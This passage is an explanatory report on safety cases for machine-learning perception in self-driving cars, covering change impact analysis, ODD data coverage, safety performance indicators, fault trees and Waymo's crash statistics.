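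Even a much faster checker would not solve the problem of tracing changes. In conventional software, the evidence for other components may stay valid when one component is edited, but nobody can trace a neural network's requirements to particular parts of it. Gauerhof (2024), in the dissertation *Essential properties for safe behaviour of a perception function in automated driving*, therefore proposes linking requirements, ODD descriptions, datasets, labels and test results to each other instead.

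### The 2022 method for learned components

*Automating Safety Argument Change Impact Analysis for Machine Learning Components* (Cârlan, Gauerhof and colleagues, 2022) describes a method based on these links. The four researchers came from fortiss, Bosch, Mälardalen University and the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems. Cârlan and Gallina had earlier written *Enhancing State-of-the-art Safety Case Patterns to Support Change Impact Analysis* (2020) with connected systems in mind, whose operating context keeps changing.

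The 2022 method covers arguments that the data used to develop an ML component are sufficient. It starts with a change in the component's input space, the range of inputs it must handle. The method then assesses, qualitatively and quantitatively, how the change affects datasets, performance requirements and other products of the safety process, and gives the engineer recommendations for dealing with it. The researchers implemented the method in FASTEN and demonstrated it on a pedestrian detector.

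Gauerhof explains that such a change might come from tests showing that the detector's performance depends on a person's pose, which nobody had considered. Engineers then add pose to the ODD as a newly discovered triggering condition, and a safety expert has to check how this affects the argument.

The analysis can follow a change through the argument because the connections are annotated. According to Wagner and Cârlan, the annotations apply to the links from the argument to system artefacts and to the traces between elements of the argument. An annotation could record, for example, that a claim depends on the weather but not on the speed limit. Wagner and Cârlan call the analysis sound and automated. The older 2022 paper calls it semi-automated, which seems more accurate because an engineer still has to judge the recommendations.

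*Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) points out that the method works only for one argument template, and offers a generic alternative for formally defined templates. The restriction probably helps accuracy, because software can determine how snow affects a claim about data only if the claim's meaning is exactly defined, which a fixed template guarantees.

### A worked example: adding snow

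In an invented example, a team describes its detector's ODD by 4 light levels, 3 types of weather and 5 poses, which gives 4 × 3 × 5 = 60 combinations, and it has images of all of them. Adding snow as a fourth type of weather raises the total to 4 × 4 × 5 = 80. The team has no images of the 20 new combinations, so coverage drops from 100% to 75%. If the safety case requires at least 95% coverage, the drop casts doubt on the claim that the data are sufficient. A tool could list the 20 missing combinations and recommend collecting images of them.

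The performance requirements also change. A car that slows by 5.6 m/s² on a damp road needs about 17 metres to brake from 50 km/h. If it slows by only 2 m/s² on snow, it needs about 48 metres. The detector then has to recognise people from much further away, where they look smaller. Snow images taken at close range would therefore supply the missing number of images without testing the new requirement.

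The size of the gap depends on what the team counts. Sahu and Cârlan counted pairs of conditions in their railway study. Counted this way, the example here has 47 possible pairs before the change and 56 after it, so only 9 pairs (16%) have no data. Five well-chosen snow images would cover all 9 and return pair coverage to 100%, even though 15 of the 20 snow combinations would still have no data.

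Counting combinations also gives each one the same weight, however common it is. Snow at dusk may make up a large part of winter driving in one city and hardly occur in another.

A new attribute causes more trouble than a new value. Suppose the team had recorded only light and weather, which gives 12 combinations, and then discovered that pose matters. There are now 60 combinations, but none of the existing images has a pose label. Somebody has to label them all before the team can measure the gap.

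Filling the gap can also invalidate existing results for the combinations without snow, because the team will probably retrain the detector on the new snow images. *Transfer assurance for machine learning in autonomous systems*, a University of York publication, warns that engineers may be unable to predict how even small changes in the data affect a model. Current practice would therefore require a full reassessment and a new safety case. The detector may have become worse at recognising people in rain, so the team needs new results for all 80 combinations, not just the 20 with snow.

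A suitable argument structure can reduce this work. In the template by Salay and colleagues, retraining directly affects only the claims about measured misperception rates. The team has to rerun its tests, but the choice of claims and the test datasets stay the same, and software can recompute the higher-level figures.

### Tagged arguments and partial automation

In *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance*, Cheng and colleagues (2022) attach semantic tags to the argument and turn every piece of evidence into a metric or a logical formula. After a change, a query over the argument tree finds the evidence that has become invalid. Their example is a camera-based emergency braking system.

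In the snow example, one item of evidence could be the formula coverage(images, ODD) ≥ 0.95. Coverage falls to 0.75 after the change, so the query would return that item. This is a simple way to handle anything a computer can measure. It suits expert reviews less well, because a formula can record that a review took place but not whether the reviewers' reasoning still applies in snow.

Cârlan's annotations and Cheng's tags both depend on somebody attaching them correctly. If nobody has marked the assumption about the brakes as depending on the weather, a search for the effects of snow will miss it. If engineers stop checking by hand, a wrong tag could therefore do more harm than having no tool.

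*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) proposes dividing the work between tools and people. During design, engineers mark the parts of the argument that still lack evidence or need monitoring. When something changes, the analysis starts with those parts. Tools renew the evidence for claims where this takes little effort, and people handle complex or high-stakes claims. For a learned detector, tools would rerun the tests, and people would decide the harder question of whether the tests still suit the ODD.

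### Tracing datasets to the ODD

All these methods need to know which images belong to which part of the ODD. Rabe (2026), in *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs*, sets out a doctoral project to define that connection mathematically. Rabe treats the ODD as a set of scenarios, each made up of the vehicle's own motion, other road users and the surroundings. Logical constraints remove implausible scenarios, such as a car crossing a motorway. A function then assigns to each scenario s the data points D(s) that show it. In simplified form, the dataset D should have three properties:

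- Completeness: D(s) contains at least one data point for every scenario.
- Sufficient support: D(s) contains at least a chosen minimum number.
- Distribution: the share |D(s)|/|D| reflects the scenario's place in the ODD, so that the dataset is not biased.

An engineer can use the connection to find which data a new scenario lacks, or which scenarios an image supports. Images that support no scenario can be removed. According to Rabe's abstract, this should make datasets much smaller with the same performance, but tests on three public driving datasets (KITTI, Cityscapes and nuScenes) are still to come.

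According to the aviation paper *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026), the distribution property has received less attention than completeness. European aviation guidance calls for both.

*Towards Safer Cities* (2026) compares the ODD that a team has defined with the one it has recorded, and uses the difference to plan new recordings. Missing labels are a practical obstacle, especially in old datasets. Where a dataset has no weather or road labels, the paper suggests taking them from Open-Meteo, a weather service, and OpenStreetMap. These labels may be less accurate than labels taken from the recordings themselves. For example, a weather service might report snow for a city while the street in the picture is clear, which would make the coverage figure too high.

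*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) applies the ISO/PAS 8800 process to a driver assistance system. Reviewers trace the dataset requirements back to the AI system requirements and check whether 10,000 images are enough to characterise the ODD. In the snow example, 10,000 images spread evenly over the 80 combinations would give 125 for each. A detector that made no mistakes on 125 independent images of one combination could still have a true miss rate of up to about 2.4% for that combination, at 95% confidence.

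## Checking the argument against driving data

The argument in a safety case is a prediction about what the car will do on the road, even when every test result in the safety case is up to date. Once the cars are driving, the manufacturer can compare the prediction with what happens. At Edge Case Research, Cârlan worked on building that comparison into the safety case. Wagner and Cârlan published the result in 2024 as the Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework, a template that companies can adapt for their own vehicles.

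### The three pillars

The framework's top claim is that the autonomous driver is safe enough to operate in its ODD. The autonomous driver is the system of sensors and software that drives without a human. Wagner and Cârlan support this claim with three lines of argument, which they call pillars.

"Live It Right" requires the company to show that it manages safety well and has a sound safety culture, because a reader who doubts this has little reason to trust the rest of the safety case. A company would fail this requirement if it set a low bar for its first release on the grounds that later updates would fix the bugs.

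The "Engineer It Right" pillar concerns the design. The company has to follow standards such as ISO 26262 when it identifies hazards and builds functions to prevent them, and it has to check that those functions reduce the hazards in practice. For a learned component, a team can use the AMLAS patterns to fill in the lower levels of this pillar.

"Operate It Right" claims that cars in service have their operational controls in place, such as routes that avoid school zones, and that their failure rates on the road match those assumed during design. An audit can confirm that the company uses the agreed routes, but only data from the cars can show how they behave on those routes.

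### Live safety cases and safety performance indicators

Wagner and Cârlan call a safety case "live" if it always links to the latest evidence, and if software can check its claims against that evidence and detect which parts a change affects. They use the 2022 change method as their example of how to detect the affected parts. They also connect the claims to safety performance indicators (SPIs), the metrics that UL 4600 calls for.

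Engineers usually collect evidence before an assessment to support a claim. An SPI can use the same kind of number as a piece of evidence, but it shows when the claim may be false. In the invented safety case, test results supported goal 2, that the detector recognises pedestrians early enough. A matching SPI could be the number of late detections per thousand hours of driving, with a threshold. If the fleet exceeds the threshold, goal 2 needs review, even though the test results have not changed.

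Lagging SPIs measure harm or something close to it, such as crashes, near hits and traffic violations. They belong to claims near the top of the argument. Leading SPIs, such as missed detections and sensor faults, belong to claims further down. Engineers can measure them in simulation and road tests before release, and use them to predict how safe the car will be. The company has to keep comparing these predictions with the lagging SPIs to find out whether they are accurate.

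Missed detections are also hard to count, because a car cannot log a pedestrian it did not detect. The team has to find the misses afterwards, for example by looking for people who appear in the lidar data but not in the detector's output. The count will leave out anyone all the sensors missed.

### A fault tree with invented numbers

Engineers connect the two kinds of SPI with a quantitative fault tree, a model of how conditions combine to cause a hazard and how often each one occurs. The following example, in which all numbers are invented, traces one path from low sun to a collision.

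| Step | Value | Rate up to this step, per hour | Expected in 20 million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low sun causes glare | 10⁻² per hour | 10⁻² | 200,000 |
| The detector misses a pedestrian, given glare | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁵ | 200 |
| The car and the pedestrian are on a collision course, given the miss | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ | 0.2 |
| The backup system fails to brake, given all of the above | 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁹ | 0.02 |

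The estimated collision rate is the product of the four values, 10⁻⁹ per hour, or one collision in a billion hours. The steps don't have to be independent, because each probability already takes the earlier steps into account. But the team must not use the backup's general failure rate in the last row, because the glare that blinded the detector may also blind the backup if it relies on a camera too.

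If misses in glare turn out to be five times as common as the team assumed, the estimate rises to 5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, and the claim that depends on it needs review. The claim may still hold if the team allowed for up to 10⁻⁸ per hour.

The team can use fleet data to detect such a change long before anyone is hurt. In 200,000 hours of driving, it would expect two misses, or ten if the miss rate rose fivefold. An alarm set at six misses would catch the increase about 93% of the time and be triggered falsely about 2% of the time. Even at the higher rate, the team would expect only 0.001 collisions in those hours, so crash records would almost certainly not reveal the increase.

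### Why crash data come late

Serious crashes are so rare that a fleet must drive very far to measure their rate. The calculation that gave three million kilometres for a target of one undesired event per million also shows that, after n miles without a fatal crash, a company can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3/n per mile.

Koopman, in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, applied this rule to the robotaxi company Waymo. He put the rate for human drivers in the United States at roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so showing that Waymo matches it would take about 300 million miles without a fatal crash. Waymo was then giving 50,000 rides a week, and at five miles per ride it would have needed 23 years. Waymo has since grown, so the 23-year estimate is out of date, but the 300-million-mile requirement still applies. A single fatal crash would raise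 it to about 474 million miles. The calculation also assumes that no software update makes the car worse, which Koopman considers unrealistic.

A fault tree doesn't remove this problem on its own. Suppose the fleet in the example drives 20 million hours and records 200 misses, none of them on a collision course. By the same rule, the probability of a collision course after a miss could be as high as 3/200, or 1.5%, which is fifteen times the assumed value. If the team knows nothing about the backup, it has to allow for the backup always failing. The upper bound on the collision rate is then 10⁻⁵ × 0.015 = 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, the same as the rule gives without a fault tree (3 divided by 20 million).

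The benefit comes from testing the later steps separately. On a test track, engineers can switch off the main detector, steer towards a dummy and count how often the backup stops the car. A few hundred runs are enough to check a failure rate of 10%, if the engineers can reproduce the glare.

### Positive trust balance

Many people would accept self-driving cars once they cause less harm than human drivers, a criterion known as positive risk balance. In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, Koopman and Wagner (2020) point out that only large-scale deployment produces enough data to show that a car meets this criterion, but the developer needs those data to justify deployment.

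Their answer, which the Open Autonomy framework adopts, is to deploy on a reasonable expectation of safety and then reduce the uncertainty. That expectation must be based on rigorous engineering and as much testing as practicable. The developer must also have a strong safety culture and commit to using SPIs after release, responding to near misses instead of waiting for crashes.

They illustrate the uncertainty with a hypothetical programme of 10 billion simulated miles, 100 million miles of recorded driving that feeds the simulations, and 10 million miles of road tests. An event that happens on average once every 100 million miles has a 37% chance of being absent from the recordings and a 90% chance of never occurring in the road tests. If there were 1,000 such kinds of event (a number assumed here), about 370 would be missing from the recordings, and one or another of those 370 would occur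 about once every 270,000 miles.

In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman argues that companies have in effect given up on training for all such events and now rely on remote human assistants. This works only if the car can detect when it needs help, but learned systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations.

Whether positive trust balance justifies deployment depends mostly on how many miles the cars will drive. Suppose a car is ten times as deadly as an average human driver, with ten fatal crashes per 100 million miles. A pilot of one million miles would be expected to cause 0.1 fatal crashes, and the problem would probably show up in near misses before a fatal crash. Over 100 million miles, the expected number is ten. The argument is therefore persuasive for a small pilot, but for expansion only if more evidence is collected first. Koopman and Wagner recommend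 pilots but give no rule for how much evidence each expansion requires.

The approach also depends on near misses predicting crashes well, and on a company slowing its expansion when near misses increase, even if investors want it to keep growing. Other road users bear part of the risk without having agreed to it, and a company's promise to monitor its cars gives them little assurance unless someone outside the company can check that it does.

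Waymo cites a study by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, which found that deploying cars only slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting for much safer ones. However, Koopman and Wagner note that RAND's work on this question assumed that developers know exactly how safe their cars are at deployment. Positive trust balance is meant for developers who don't know this. It can justify starting deployment cautiously, but not claiming on the first day that the car is safer than a human driver.

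### Waymo's first 271 million driverless miles

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
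| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The reduction varies by type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 that human drivers would have had. For rear-end collisions, the figures were 88 and 169. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, 2025), an earlier analysis of 56.7 million miles using the same methods, found no type of crash in which Waymo did significantly worse than human drivers.

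The human injury rate includes a correction for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without it, the human rate would drop to about 2.56 per million miles, but the reduction would still be about 74%.

Research by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American organisation funded by insurers, also provides independent support. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers over about 50 million miles. They also had 68% fewer crashes of the kind a person would typically report to the police. That reduction was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers, though the sample was small. The researchers had to judge from each report whether an ordinary driver would have called the police, so the 68% is less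 certain than it looks. They could not calculate rates for other companies, which don't publish their driverless mileage.

### What injury rates leave unsettled

The evidence that Waymo's cars are involved in fewer injury crashes is strong, but Waymo says that it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result on fatal crashes, and it gives no separate count of them. Its percentages imply about three crashes with a serious injury or a death, excluding any for which it could not obtain a police report. The 95% upper bound on the fatal crash rate is 1.1 per 100 million miles if none of the three was fatal, and 2.9 if all of them were. Neither bound is below Koopman's rough figure of one for human drivers.

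The data also combine many software versions. Recent versions have driven most of the miles, but a new release could contain a defect that doesn't show up in the average. The comparison includes drunk and distracted human drivers, so it doesn't show how Waymo compares with a sober, attentive driver.

The figures also do not apply to every road. They exclude freeways, and the five areas get little or no snow. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts also have reservations because the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance.

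Popov (2026), in *Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles*, explains why a single average can mislead when a company expands. The overall accident rate is the sum of the rates in the different driving conditions, each weighted by its share of the miles:

overall rate = Σ P(condition) × rate(condition)

In an invented example, a car's estimated accident rate is one per million miles by day and ten at night in rain. If 10% of its miles are at night in rain, the overall rate is 1.9. Some accident-free driving then lowers the two estimates to 0.9 and 9, but the share of rainy night driving rises to 30%. The overall estimate rises to 3.3, even though the car has had no new accidents. Popov found the same effect in his statistical model, and a calculation that uses only total miles and total accidents would miss it. Separate SPIs for each condition would show the shift.

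Crash counts are also weak evidence about causes. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and many involved serious mistakes by other drivers. A detector could become worse at recognising pedestrians without much effect on such a total. Waymo uses its safety case to decide beforehand whether a new release is safe enough, and treats the crash data only as a later check on that process.

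### How Waymo and Aurora arrange the argument

Wagner and Carlan compare their framework with those of Waymo and Aurora, another American developer of self-driving vehicles.

| Part of the argument | Open Autonomy | Aurora | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Live It Right | The enterprise is trustworthy | No matching layer |
| Engineering | Engineer It Right | The vehicle drives well in normal operation, fails safely, and copes with foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events | The hardware is robust and secure; the driving behaviour is safe |
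| Operation | Operate It Right | The company continuously evaluates and improves the vehicle and its safety processes | Deployment and operations are safe |

Aurora's division is more useful than the Open Autonomy framework's for separating kinds of failure. A detector that misses pedestrians in ordinary daylight undermines the claim about normal operation, while a car that keeps driving after its camera fails undermines the claim about failing safely. The Open Autonomy framework puts both failures under engineering.

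Waymo's top goal is the absence of unreasonable risk. It divides hazards into architectural, behavioural and operational, which correspond roughly to its three layers. It has no separate layer for the organisation, but may cover the subject elsewhere in the argument. Waymo also has a procedure for judging how credible the finished argument and its evidence are. Wagner and Cârlan offer templates and checklists for the same purpose.

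They present the overlap between the frameworks as a sign that theirs covers what companies need. But the overlap with Aurora's is weak support, because Aurora took over its framework from Uber's self-driving unit, and a team from Edge Case Research had reviewed it before Uber published it.

### Gaps in the framework

Edge Case Research sells safety services, and it has published only part of what a team would need. It has made the first nine levels of the argument public, compared with four for Aurora's. But Wagner and Carlan say the company doesn't intend to publish its templates for the work products that serve as evidence, and the catalogue of SPIs was still unpublished. An outside team can therefore copy the structure of the argument, but has to work out for itself what makes a good hazard list or a sensible threshold.

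Wagner and Cârlan say that the framework grew out of years of work with the industry, but they report no trial of it, so readers can't tell how much work a live safety case takes or whether its SPIs give useful warnings. The framework also leaves out cybersecurity, which they plan to add. Until then, a company could complete all three pillars without considering an attacker who tampers with the camera images.

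The most practical gap is what to do when an SPI exceeds its threshold. Wagner and Cârlan mention grounding the fleet as one option, but don't say how a company should weigh safety against keeping its service running. In the glare example, the company could ground every car after the sixth miss, keep cars off the affected streets when the sun is low, or keep driving as usual while engineers investigate. It would do better to choose before release and record the choice next to the threshold, because once the sixth miss occurs, delay exposes more pedestrians to risk while grounding cars costs the company money.
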